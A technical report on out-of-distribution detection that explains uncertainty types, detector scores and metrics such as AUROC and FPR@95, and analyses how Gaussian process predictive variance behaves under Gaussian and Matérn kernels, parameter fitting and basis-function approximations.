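# Out-of-distribution detection with ensemble disagreement and Gaussian process uncertainty

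## Unfamiliar inputs, kinds of uncertainty and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that differ from the data it was trained on. It is needed because a trained model returns an answer for any input of the right format, even an unsuitable one. For example, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) tests an image classifier on a photograph of a house number. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories of animals and vehicles. Although none of these categories fits a house number, the classifier gave one of them a probability of 0.99, compared with 1.0 for its answer on an ordinary CIFAR-10 picture.

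*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reported such overconfidence in a network that classifies handwritten digits. When the network was given random noise, the average probability of the digit it chose was 91%. Ten years later, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) still describes confident errors on OOD inputs as common. It also compares 56 networks that share an architecture but have different training recipes, and finds that accuracy on familiar images does not reliably predict how well a network supports OOD detection. Even a more accurate model therefore needs a separate warning signal. Two common candidates are the disagreement among several separately trained networks (a deep ensemble) and the predictive variance of a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. A system can use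 either one to decide when to brake, abstain or ask a person.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that there is no universal mathematical definition of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Their working definition covers inputs that are unlikely under the training input distribution $p(x)$ and inputs outside its support (the region where $p(x) > 0$). This report uses "OOD" in that sense from here on, though both parts of the definition have difficulties.

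Low density is a poor guide to where an input came from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The points −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar curve, but 2 is about seven times as likely under the OOD curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely. Telling them apart requires the ratio of the two densities, and the OOD density is normally unknown. Density also depends on the choice of coordinates, so converting measurements to a logarithmic scale can change how they rank.

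Support gives a cleaner but stricter criterion. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, found that even the field's founding papers lack a formal definition of OOD, and proposed one. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if practically all of its probability lies where the reference distribution has practically none. The second bell curve above therefore isn't OOD, because two bell curves overlap everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in the general case when supports overlap.

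Researchers who work on classifiers often ignore density and count an input as OOD if its true class was absent from training. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a standard survey, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) treat this as the mainstream meaning. They also offer a looser one, which covers inputs to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise. The boundary then depends on the application, which may be unavoidable. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who could draw an absolute boundary in advance would already have a perfect detector. They instead define OOD case by case, for instance as skin photographs with ink marks when the training photographs had none.

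As the ink marks illustrate, the literature distinguishes *semantic shift*, where inputs come from new classes, from *covariate shift*, where the classes stay the same but the conditions change. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) contrasts a driving system that encounters a bicycle but has no bicycle category with one that encounters familiar categories at night. In the second case, $p(x)$ changes but the relation between image and correct label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same.

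Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the night-time image. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because it is still a dog. Li and colleagues add that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to such changes, so it is odd to expect the same network's output to reveal them. Safety engineers have reason to be stricter. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, start from the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the developers have argued that a system is safe. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside that domain for a car developed for the European market. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may handle it no better if the training set holds only a few examples. In this report, both new classes and changed conditions can count as OOD,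 because the use of a fallback depends on whether the model's answer can be trusted. Results that concern only new classes need to be labelled as such.

*Near* and *far* OOD inputs are, roughly, the hard and the easy cases, but papers draw the line in different places:

- In its first version, *OpenOOD* (2022) reserved "near" for datasets with new classes and no other obvious change, and "far" for datasets where the style or domain changes as well.
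- For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues group by content. Photographs of other objects are near; digits, textures and scenery are far.
- For ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, they group by how hard existing detectors find each dataset.
- *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* calls a case far when a fixed minimum distance separates the two supports.

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, still tests on datasets from the ImageNet near and far groups. All these schemes are based on the assumption that inputs become easier to detect as they become less like the training data. Anthony and colleagues found an exception with a skin-lesion classifier. A detector that measures distance in the network's internal features had a 31.5% higher AUROC (a detection measure explained below) for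 red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, which does not.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data themselves, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a model that predicts steering angles from recordings of human drivers. Where a road splits, about half the drivers in the middle lane go left and half go right. More recordings would only confirm the even split. This matters in practice because the average of "left" and "right" points straight at the divider. There are no recordings off the road, and many models that match the drivers' steering everywhere on the road make different predictions there.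 The uncertainty about which of these models is right is epistemic.

Epistemic uncertainty matters more for OOD detection, since an ambiguous input can still be familiar. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys attempts to formalize the distinction, which has proved difficult. One reason is that the boundary depends on what one measures. In Henning's example, a coin flip is aleatoric for someone who sees only the coin. For someone who measures the throw, the outcome follows from mechanics, and the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing the mechanics, which data can remedy.

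Whether more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs an example with two regions. All training data come from region 0, where labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, every label equals the same fixed, hidden bit. Someone who must predict a label in region 1 is completely uncertain, and no amount of data from region 0 will help, but a single observation from region 1 would remove the uncertainty. This uncertainty is epistemic, since a person who knew the bit would have none. OOD inputs are often in this position, so collecting more of the usual data may not reduce the uncertainty about them.

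Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critique of the two-way split, considers a learner who has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each predicting a different answer with certainty. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain. Most signals examined in this field are based on disagreement.

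### A score and a threshold

Every detector has a scoring function $S(x)$, which assigns each input a number, and a threshold $\lambda$. The detector flags the input as OOD if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and otherwise lets it pass. Throughout, a higher score indicates that an input is more likely to be OOD.

The simplest scores need only one ordinary classifier. Its last layer outputs a real number for each of $K$ classes, the *logits* $f_1, \dots, f_K$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

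$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the *maximum softmax probability*, the largest of the $p_k$, as a baseline. It is high for familiar inputs, so a detector uses its negative. *Softmax entropy*, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, takes the whole distribution into account; it is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal shares. Liu and colleagues proposed the *energy*,

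$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j},$$

which is low when at least one logit is large. (Their general formula includes a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.)

Energy preserves information in the overall level of the logits that the softmax discards. Suppose a three-class network produces logits (9, 3, 1) for one input and (7, 1, −1) for another. The gaps between the logits are identical, so both inputs have a maximum softmax probability of 0.997 and the same entropy, but their energies are −9.0 and −7.0. Training lowers energy on the training data, so a higher energy is a sign that an input is unfamiliar. For the house number and the familiar picture, the softmax gave 0.99 and 1.0, while the energies were −7.11 and −11.19.

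### AUROC and FPR@95

Suppose a detector has scored ten inputs, five of each kind:

| Kind of input | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores above a random in-distribution input. With five inputs of each kind, there are 25 pairs. The OOD inputs at 0.80 and 0.90 score above all five in-distribution inputs, and each of the other three scores above four, so the OOD input scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs and the AUROC is 0.88. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel could get an AUROC of 0.90 for noise even though it received 91% confidence on average, because real digits usually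 received even higher confidence.

Unlike AUROC, FPR@95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) uses a fixed threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution inputs, all five must pass, so the threshold has to sit just above 0.60, the score of the one odd in-distribution input. Three of the five OOD inputs fall below that threshold, so FPR@95 is 60%, even though the detector's AUROC looked respectable.

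Papers differ on which class is "positive", and the choice changes FPR@95. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as positive, as in the calculation just given. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their threshold must catch 95% of the OOD inputs, and their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake. In the toy set, that threshold is 0.30 and flags one of the five familiar inputs, so the same detector scores 20% instead of 60%. AUROC is the same either way, provided the sign of the score flips with the labels. From here on, this report treats in-distribution inputs as positive for FPR@95, because engineers can then set the threshold with familiar data alone, which is usually all they have. FPR@95 is therefore always the share of OOD inputs missed. A familiar input that the detector flags is a *false alarm*. Neither measure depends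 on how rare OOD inputs are, though rarity strongly affects the share of alarms that are false.

The two measures can also rank detectors differently on real data. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers as the OOD set, Liu and colleagues found that replacing softmax probability with energy improved FPR@95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but worsened AUROC from 0.919 to 0.910. Averaged over six OOD sets, energy was better on both measures.

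Zhang and colleagues ran the same two scores on larger benchmarks, with these AUROCs:

| Training data | Softmax, near | Softmax, far | Energy, near | Energy, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.809 | 0.798 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.759 | 0.895 |

The energy score has no consistent advantage on near inputs. The gap between near and far inputs on ImageNet is wide partly because the benchmark's designers sorted those datasets by difficulty. On CIFAR-100 they sorted by content, and the far group, which was supposed to be easier, was slightly harder for both scores.

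A detector with one of these AUROCs can still miss many OOD images. Across 14 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data, Li and colleagues found an average FPR@95 above 60% for softmax probability, entropy, energy and the largest logit. They attribute the misses to a mismatch between what the scores measure and what a detector needs. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate them, and it can confidently label an aeroplane that happens to share some of those features. The opposite error also occurs, because many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes. Predictions for these familiar but ambiguous pictures are so uncertain that the scores separate them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A single network's softmax probabilities mix the two kinds of uncertainty, so an even split between two classes can mean either that the picture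 is ambiguous or that the network has never seen anything like it.

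## Gaussian process variance and when it grows away from the data

A Gaussian process (GP) has separate variance terms for measurement noise and for the uncertainty about the underlying function that remains after fitting the data. The second is the *predictive variance*, which a detector can use directly as its score $S(x)$. Whether it rises on unfamiliar inputs depends on the kernel, the amount of data and the approximations the software makes.

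Under a GP, a function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a kernel specify the distribution over functions completely. The mean function $m(x)$ is the prediction before any data arrive, and most users set it to zero. The kernel $k(x, x')$ is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, so $k(x,x)$ is the prior variance at $x$. The most popular choice is the Gaussian kernel, also known as the squared exponential or RBF (radial basis function) kernel:

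$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length scale $\ell$ sets how fast the correlation fades with distance. The correlation is 0.61 between inputs one length scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. The name "Gaussian kernel" is slightly misleading because a Gaussian process can use any valid kernel, and much of what follows depends on how this kernel differs from others.

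### The predictive mean and variance

Suppose there are $n$ training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$, each equal to the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Conditioning the GP on these data gives another GP, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m})$$

$$V(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}(x)$$

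The vector $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds the covariances between the new input and each training input. The $n \times n$ matrix $K$ holds the covariances among the training inputs, and $\sigma^2 I$ adds the noise variance along its diagonal. The vector $\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m}$ holds the difference between each training output and its prior mean. The matrix inverse prevents double-counting when training inputs are close together and so carry nearly the same information.

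The variance formula takes the prior variance $k(x,x)$ and subtracts the part that the data explain, so $V(x)$ always lies between zero and $k(x,x)$. $V(x)$ is the variance of the function's value at $x$, and a new measurement there has variance $V(x) + \sigma^2$ because it includes noise. If the kernel is right and the noise is equally strong everywhere, $V(x)$ is the epistemic part and $\sigma^2$ is the aleatoric part.

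### One observation

The smallest example already shows most of the behaviour. Take the Gaussian kernel with length scale 1, prior mean 0, prior variance 1 and no noise, and observe the value 2 at $x = 0$. Then $K = 1$ and $\mathbf{k}(x) = e^{-x^2/2}$, so the formulas reduce to

$$\mu(x) = 2e^{-x^2/2}, \qquad V(x) = 1 - e^{-x^2}.$$

| $x$ | Predictive mean | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
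| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.9999 |

Far from the data, the variance saturates at its prior value. An input at 3 and an input at 300 get practically the same score, so the score separates far inputs from near ones but doesn't measure how far they are. A threshold $\lambda$ on the variance sets a distance beyond which the detector flags every input. With $\lambda = 0.9$, that distance is about 1.5 length scales from the observation, so the choice of length scale largely determines which inputs count as unfamiliar. With $\lambda$ above 1, the detector never flags anything. Saturation requires a kernel that falls to zero with distance, and a periodic kernel, for instance, does not.

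As the variance grows, the mean returns to the prior mean. At $x = 3$ the model predicts 0.02, although the only observed value is 2. If a drone's model of obstacle distance had a prior mean of 50 metres, it would predict 50 metres of free space in surroundings unlike any in its data, and only the variance would show that the prediction came from the prior and not from the data.

The formula for $V(x)$ does not include the outputs $\mathbf{y}$, so every variance in the table would be the same if the observation had been 200 instead of 2. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation* (Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) calls this clearly undesirable, because two wildly different functions get equally wide error bars if they are measured at the same inputs. For OOD detection it is partly an advantage, since the aim is to detect whether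 the input is familiar. But if the function is much rougher than the kernel assumes, the variance does not change. The outputs affect the variance only when they are used to choose the kernel's parameters.

### The analogy with density estimation

The variance can look like an upside-down estimate of the input density $p(x)$. D'Angelo and Henning rewrite it as

$$V(x) = k(x,x) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x)\, k(x,x_i), \qquad \boldsymbol\beta(x) = (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

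A kernel density estimate places a bump on each training input and averages the bumps, so it is high where training inputs are common. The sum above also adds bumps centred on the training inputs. With the Gaussian kernel the prior variance is constant, so $V(x)$ is, very loosely, a constant minus $p(x)$. In two dimensions the analogy can work well. D'Angelo and Henning drew 50 training points from two concentric rings, and the Gaussian kernel gave high variance both in the empty centre and between the rings.

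Still, the variance at an input depends more on whether there are data nearby than on how many. Suppose we repeat the measurement at $x = 0$ a hundred times. A density estimate would give that point a hundred times the weight of a point measured once, whereas the variance of a noise-free GP doesn't change after the first measurement. With noise, $n$ repeats give $V(x) = 1 - e^{-x^2}\, n/(n+\sigma^2)$. For $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the variance at $x=0$ falls from 0.09 after one measurement to 0.001 after a hundred, while the variance at $x=2$ stays at 0.98. A rare kind of input can therefore have low variance after only a few examples. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict the function, but the same input would still count as OOD if OOD is defined as low density.

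The analogy also weakens in high dimensions because the distances in the kernel stop matching what people mean by similarity. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, leaves the picture looking much the same but moves it a distance of 2.8. If the original is the only training image, the variance at the altered one is 0.9996 with length scale 1 and 0.08 with length scale 10.

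D'Angelo and Henning tested this on handwritten digits of that size. They trained GPs on 1,000 images of two digits, coded as −1 and 1, and repeated the experiment for five pairs of digits. The OOD images were either the other eight digits or pictures of clothing. The averages were:

| Length scale | Accuracy on familiar digits | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
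| 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |

The length scale hardly affects accuracy but changes detection a good deal, and its best value differs between the two OOD sets. A kernel derived from an infinitely wide neural network, to which the density argument does not apply, reached 0.884 and 0.995, so the Gaussian kernel's closer link to density brought no clear benefit here. D'Angelo and Henning trace the errors to the distances between images. A short length scale leaves some familiar test digits outside the low-variance region, while a long one puts some OOD images inside it. No length scale can avoid both errors, because some OOD images lie closer to the training images than some test digits do. They suggest that a distance metric suited to images might avoid both.

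### Low variance where there are no data

The weights $\beta_i(x)$ can be negative with as few as two observations, although D'Angelo and Henning also take them to be non-negative, like the weights in a density estimate. For noise-free observations at 0 and 1, with the length scale still at 1, the weights at $x = 2$ are −0.37 for the observation at 0 and 0.83 for the one at 1. With a zero prior mean, these are also the weights in the predictive mean, so the model is extrapolating. For a fixed value at 1, a lower value at 0 gives a higher prediction at 2.

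Extrapolating from several observations also lowers the variance. With only the observation at 1, the variance at 2 is 0.63. The observation at 0 is two length scales away and would reduce the variance by only 0.02 on its own. Adding it to the observation at 1 reduces the variance by 0.09, to 0.55, because the two together give information about the slope. A third point would add information about the curvature, and so on. Distant points can therefore reduce the variance far more together than any of them does alone. Density estimation has no counterpart to this effect.

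*Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (Karvonen and Oates, 2026) gives an extreme example of this effect. In its main illustration, the region of interest is the square where both coordinates lie between −2 and 2, and all the data form a grid in one corner, where both coordinates lie between 1 and 2. With the Gaussian kernel and length scale 2, the variance is practically zero throughout the square where both coordinates lie between 0 and 1, even though the only data point there is at the corner (1, 1). Adding points to the grid rapidly shrinks the variance over the entire region.

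For one-dimensional, noise-free data they prove a bound. If all $n$ training inputs lie somewhere in the interval $[a,b]$, then everywhere in that interval

$$V(x) \le 2\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(b-a)}{\ell}\right)^{2n}\frac{1}{n!}.$$

For an interval of length 1, a length scale of 2 and five points, the term in brackets is $1/\sqrt{2}$. Its tenth power is $1/32$, so the bound is $2/(32 \times 120)$, or about 0.0005. With ten points it is about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. The bound does not depend on where the points are in the interval. Even if all five were in the first tenth, the variance at the far end would be at most 0.0005, which corresponds to about 2% of the prior standard deviation.

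This certainty follows from a bound on the error of polynomial interpolation. Without noise, $V(x)$ equals the smallest worst-case squared error at $x$ that any weighted sum of the observed values can achieve. The worst case is over functions with norm at most 1 in a family that the kernel defines. Interpolating the $n$ observations with a polynomial is one such weighted sum, so its worst-case squared error is an upper bound on $V(x)$. By a standard result, the interpolation error is at most $(b-a)^n/n!$ times the largest absolute value of the function's $n$th derivative. For the Gaussian kernel, these derivatives grow slowly enough with $n$ that dividing by $n!$ drives the bound to zero.

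The calculation relies on an assumption that few users intend to make, which is that the true function is *analytic*, like the functions in the Gaussian kernel's family. An analytic function's values in any small neighbourhood determine it everywhere, through the Taylor series. If the true function is analytic, the low variance is justified, because a GP is overconfident only if its standard deviation is much smaller than its actual error. Karvonen and Oates grant that the kernel often works well, but they object to using it as a default when little is known about the function. Two common software packages, GPy and scikit-learn, use it as their default.

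### Kernels that need data nearby

The usual alternative is the Matérn family, which has a smoothness parameter $\nu$. With $r = \lVert x-x'\rVert$, two members are

$$k_{1/2} = e^{-r/\ell}, \qquad k_{3/2} = \left(1+\frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\ell}\right)e^{-\sqrt{3}\,r/\ell}.$$

Functions drawn from a GP with a Matérn kernel are continuous but jagged when $\nu = 1/2$ and have one derivative when $\nu = 3/2$. As $\nu$ goes to infinity, the kernel approaches the Gaussian kernel.

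For these kernels Karvonen and Oates prove a bound in the opposite direction. If $\delta(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input, and that distance is at most 1, then

$$V(x) \ge C\,\delta(x)^{2\nu}.$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on the data or the noise. The variance at $x$ can therefore approach zero only if training inputs come arbitrarily close to $x$, no matter how many lie farther away. For $\nu = 3/2$, the lower bound is proportional to $\delta^3$, so halving the distance lowers it eightfold. The theorem does not specify the size of $C$, so the bound may be small.

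For $\nu = 1/2$ in one dimension, once the nearest value is known without noise, points further back don't reduce the variance. With five points in the first tenth of the unit interval, the last of them at 0.1, and the length scale still at 2, the Matérn variance at $x=1$ is exactly $1 - e^{-0.9}$, or about 0.59. It would be the same with five thousand points in that tenth if the last were still at 0.1. The Gaussian kernel's variance at $x=1$ is at most 0.0005.

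The two kinds of kernel differ in their spectral density, which describes how much of the random functions' variation lies at each frequency. If the density decays exponentially or faster as frequency rises, the kernel is analytic, and the variance vanishes everywhere once the data fill any open region. For kernels whose density decays only as a power of the frequency, such as Matérn kernels, the variance vanishes only at points the data get arbitrarily close to. Karvonen and Oates suggest a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3/2$ or $\nu = 5/2$ as a default, much as the statistician Michael Stein recommended Matérn kernels in 1999.

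### Distance against data

The one-point example showed variance climbing back to its prior value, and the theorem shows it collapsing to zero where there are no data. Both hold for the Gaussian kernel, because they concern different limits. If the data set is fixed and the input moves away, every entry of $\mathbf{k}(x)$ goes to zero and the variance returns to 1. If the input is fixed and the data grow, even within one small patch, the variance at that input goes to zero:

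$$\lim_{\lVert x\rVert\to\infty} V(x \mid n \text{ points}) = 1 \quad\text{for every } n, \qquad \lim_{n\to\infty} V(x \mid n \text{ points}) = 0 \quad\text{for every } x.$$

The variance is low in a zone around the data, and this zone widens as data accumulate. With length scale 2 and no noise, the one-dimensional bound guarantees a variance below 0.5 over an interval whose length grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, from 2 for five points to 2.8 for ten and 8.7 for a hundred. The variance is still high outside the zone, so a test on very distant inputs will make the detector look sound, whichever kernel it uses.

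In practice, many inputs, such as pixel brightness, joint angles and sensor readings, are bounded, while the amount of data keeps growing. If engineers keep recording under the same conditions, a detector with the Gaussian kernel and a fixed threshold can flag fewer and fewer of the conditions they have never recorded. This does harm in cases like Young's example, where no amount of data from one region gives any information about another, because the variance in the second region falls even though the true function there remains unknown.

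High dimension is one of three things that limit the danger. In $d$ dimensions, Karvonen and Oates prove their rate for data that contain a grid, and the number of points along each axis replaces $n$. A grid with five values per axis has 25 points in two dimensions but almost ten million in ten. They also prove, without a rate, that the variance goes to zero on every bounded region if the points become dense in some open patch, however small. In practice, 784-pixel images cannot be sampled that densely.

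If all the training inputs lie on a flat surface, or on any other surface where some polynomial equals zero, the variance at each point off the surface has a positive lower bound, no matter how many training points there are. For example, if a robot has collected all its data with the same payload, the variance with the Gaussian kernel for a payload that differs by $h$ never falls below $1 - e^{-h^2/\ell^2}$, the same expression as in the one-point example. If the payload varied even slightly, so that the data filled a thin slab, this lower bound would disappear in the limit of unlimited data.

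Noise is the most important of the three in ordinary use. In the earlier example of five evenly spaced points in the first tenth of the interval, with length scale 2, adding noise with a variance of 0.01, a hundredth of the prior variance, raises the Gaussian kernel's variance at $x = 1$ to about 0.18, more than 300 times the noise-free bound. The measurements still determine the function's level well, but over such a short stretch the noise hides the slope and higher derivatives. About 430 such measurements reduce the variance to 0.04 because they reveal most of the slope. Karvonen and Oates accordingly call the kernel far less dangerous in noisy regression than in noise-free interpolation, though the variance still goes to zero as the number of measurements goes to infinity.

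Software often adds a little noise even when the data have none. With the Gaussian kernel and length scale 2, just eight evenly spaced points on the unit interval make the matrix $K$ too ill-conditioned for double-precision arithmetic. The package GPy therefore adds $10^{-8}$ to the diagonal by default, and the package GPyTorch adds $10^{-6}$. This stabilizes the computation but also raises the variance a little. Karvonen and Oates object that it changes the model the user chose, and argue that a Matérn kernel would largely have avoided the problem.

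### What fitting the kernel repairs

So far the kernel's parameters have been fixed, but users normally fit them by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed outputs most probable. The variance then depends on the outputs through the fitted parameters, though fitting may not correct a bad kernel.

The simplest parameter is an overall scale $s^2$ that multiplies the kernel. For noise-free data and a zero prior mean, its estimate is

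$$\hat s^2 = \frac{\mathbf{y}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{n}.$$

In the one-point example this is $2^2 = 4$, so every variance in the table is multiplied by 4. An observed value of 200 would multiply them by 40,000. Larger or rougher outputs widen the error bars by the same factor everywhere.

Karvonen and colleagues show how much fitting the kernel's scale limits overconfidence for Matérn-type kernels and noise-free data. With a fitted scale, the ratio of the actual error to the GP's standard deviation grows no faster than about $\sqrt{N}$ in the number of points $N$, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the kernel is much smoother than the function. They call this "slow" overconfidence. With a fixed scale, the corresponding bound, which they derive for integrals of the function, grows as $N^{(\alpha-\beta)/d}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smoothness of the kernel and of the function,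 and $d$ is the input dimension. For 100 points in one dimension, with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the bounds allow a ratio of 10,000 with a fixed scale and about 10 with a fitted one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their simulations suggest that the actual overconfidence with a fitted scale is milder than the bound.

For functions rougher than the kernel's own family, however, the theorem requires training points that cover the region evenly. It therefore doesn't apply to these functions when the region has a large hole, which is the case that matters for OOD detection. Fitting the scale can also make the variance a more accurate error bar, but it cannot make the GP better at distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. It multiplies every score by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. AUROC is therefore unchanged, as is FPR@95 once the threshold has been reset.

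Even using the result as an error bar involves a trade-off. In *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function*, Wang (2020) studies a fixed function from the kernel's own family, with the scale fitted by maximum likelihood. Wang proves that no choice of the noise term added to the diagonal of $K$ gives both the best achievable rate of prediction error and reliable confidence intervals.

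The length scale does change the order of the scores, but Karvonen and Oates show that fitting it does not remove the underlying problem with the Gaussian kernel. A length scale that shrinks as data arrive slows the fall of the variance everywhere alike. If the user shrinks it just enough for the variance among the data to fall as $n^{-2s}$, a rate typical of a Matérn kernel, the variance in the empty part of the region falls at least that fast too. With a Matérn kernel, the same rate would hold across the region only if the data covered the whole region. A length scale that varies from place to place could let the variance fall more slowly in the empty part, but it would make the model more complicated.

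The fitted length scale can also be wrong for inputs that resemble the training data. In *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, Hadji and Szábo (2019) analyse a kernel closely related to the Gaussian, with its length scale fitted by maximum likelihood. For a broad class of functions with limited smoothness, they prove that the probability that the GP's credible set contains the true function goes to zero as data accumulate. The fitted length scale is too long, so the model smooths away real detail. For analytic functions, however, the sets are reliable once widened by a constant.

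Their simulations show the effect at ordinary sample sizes. They drew inputs evenly at random between 0 and 1, measured a fixed function with noise, fitted a GP with the Gaussian kernel and checked whether its 95% interval contained the true value. Over 100 repetitions the frequencies were:

| Place | 100 points | 500 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.25$ | 84% | 69% | 57% |
| $x = 0.3188$, the function's peak | 1% | 1% | 0% |
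| $x = 0.75$ | 98% | 92% | 97% |

More data made the intervals worse at 0.25, and at the peak they almost never contained the true value. All three places lie well inside the data, so an OOD detector should not flag them. So low variance at a familiar input does not guarantee a correct prediction.

Hadji and Szábo tried two repairs. Widening the intervals by a factor of $\log n$ raised the frequencies to between 96% and 100%, but made the intervals about seven times as wide at 1,000 points. Shortening the fitted length scale by an amount that grows slowly with $n$ made them only slightly more than twice as wide at 1,000 points. This brought the frequency at 0.25 to 97% or 98%, but the frequency at the peak reached only 35% to 55%. A shorter length scale also affects detection, because it narrows the low-variance zone around the data. No one can check from the training data alone whether the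 narrower zone has the right width, because the outputs at familiar inputs do not show how the function behaves elsewhere.

### Models with finitely many basis functions

The exact formulas are expensive. Inverting an $n \times n$ matrix takes a number of operations proportional to $n^3$, about $10^{12}$ for 10,000 training points. Many practical GPs therefore use an approximation that builds every function from $M$ fixed *basis functions*, with $M$ much smaller than $n$:

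$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,\phi_j(x).$$

A linear model $f(x) = \sum_j w_j \phi_j(x)$ whose weights $w_j$ have independent Gaussian priors with variance $s^2$ is a GP with prior variance $s^2\sum_j \phi_j(x)^2$. If the basis functions are bumps centred on some of the training inputs, they all approach zero far from the data, and so does the prior variance. Conditioning on data can only reduce the variance further, so the predictive variance is lowest far from the data, where there is the least information about the function.

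Suppose the finite model has one basis function, $\phi(x) = e^{-x^2/2}$, whose weight has prior variance 1, and we make one observation at 0 with noise variance 0.1. The finite model then has variance $V(x) = 0.091\,e^{-x^2}$, while the full GP with the Gaussian kernel and the same observation has $V(x) = 1 - 0.91\,e^{-x^2}$. Both variances are 0.091 at the observation, but at $x = 2$ the finite model's is 0.002 and the full GP's is 0.98. A detector that flags high variance under the finite model would therefore pass the unfamiliar input at $x = 2$ more readily than the observed input at 0.

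Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela described this reversal in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation* (2005). The relevance vector machine is a regression method that keeps basis functions on only a few of the training inputs. They fix the problem by adding one more basis function at prediction time, centred on the new input. This restores the missing prior variance there but requires extra computation for each prediction. Other approximations add back the part of the kernel that the basis functions leave out.

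Basis functions that do not fade, such as sine waves, avoid the reversal, but a model with $M$ of them has only $M$ weights to learn. Once $M$ well-placed noise-free observations determine those weights, the variance is zero everywhere. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many basis functions, yet it comes close to this behaviour over short distances. In the example with five noisy points, the function's level and slope at the data account for 98% of the prior variance at $x=1$.

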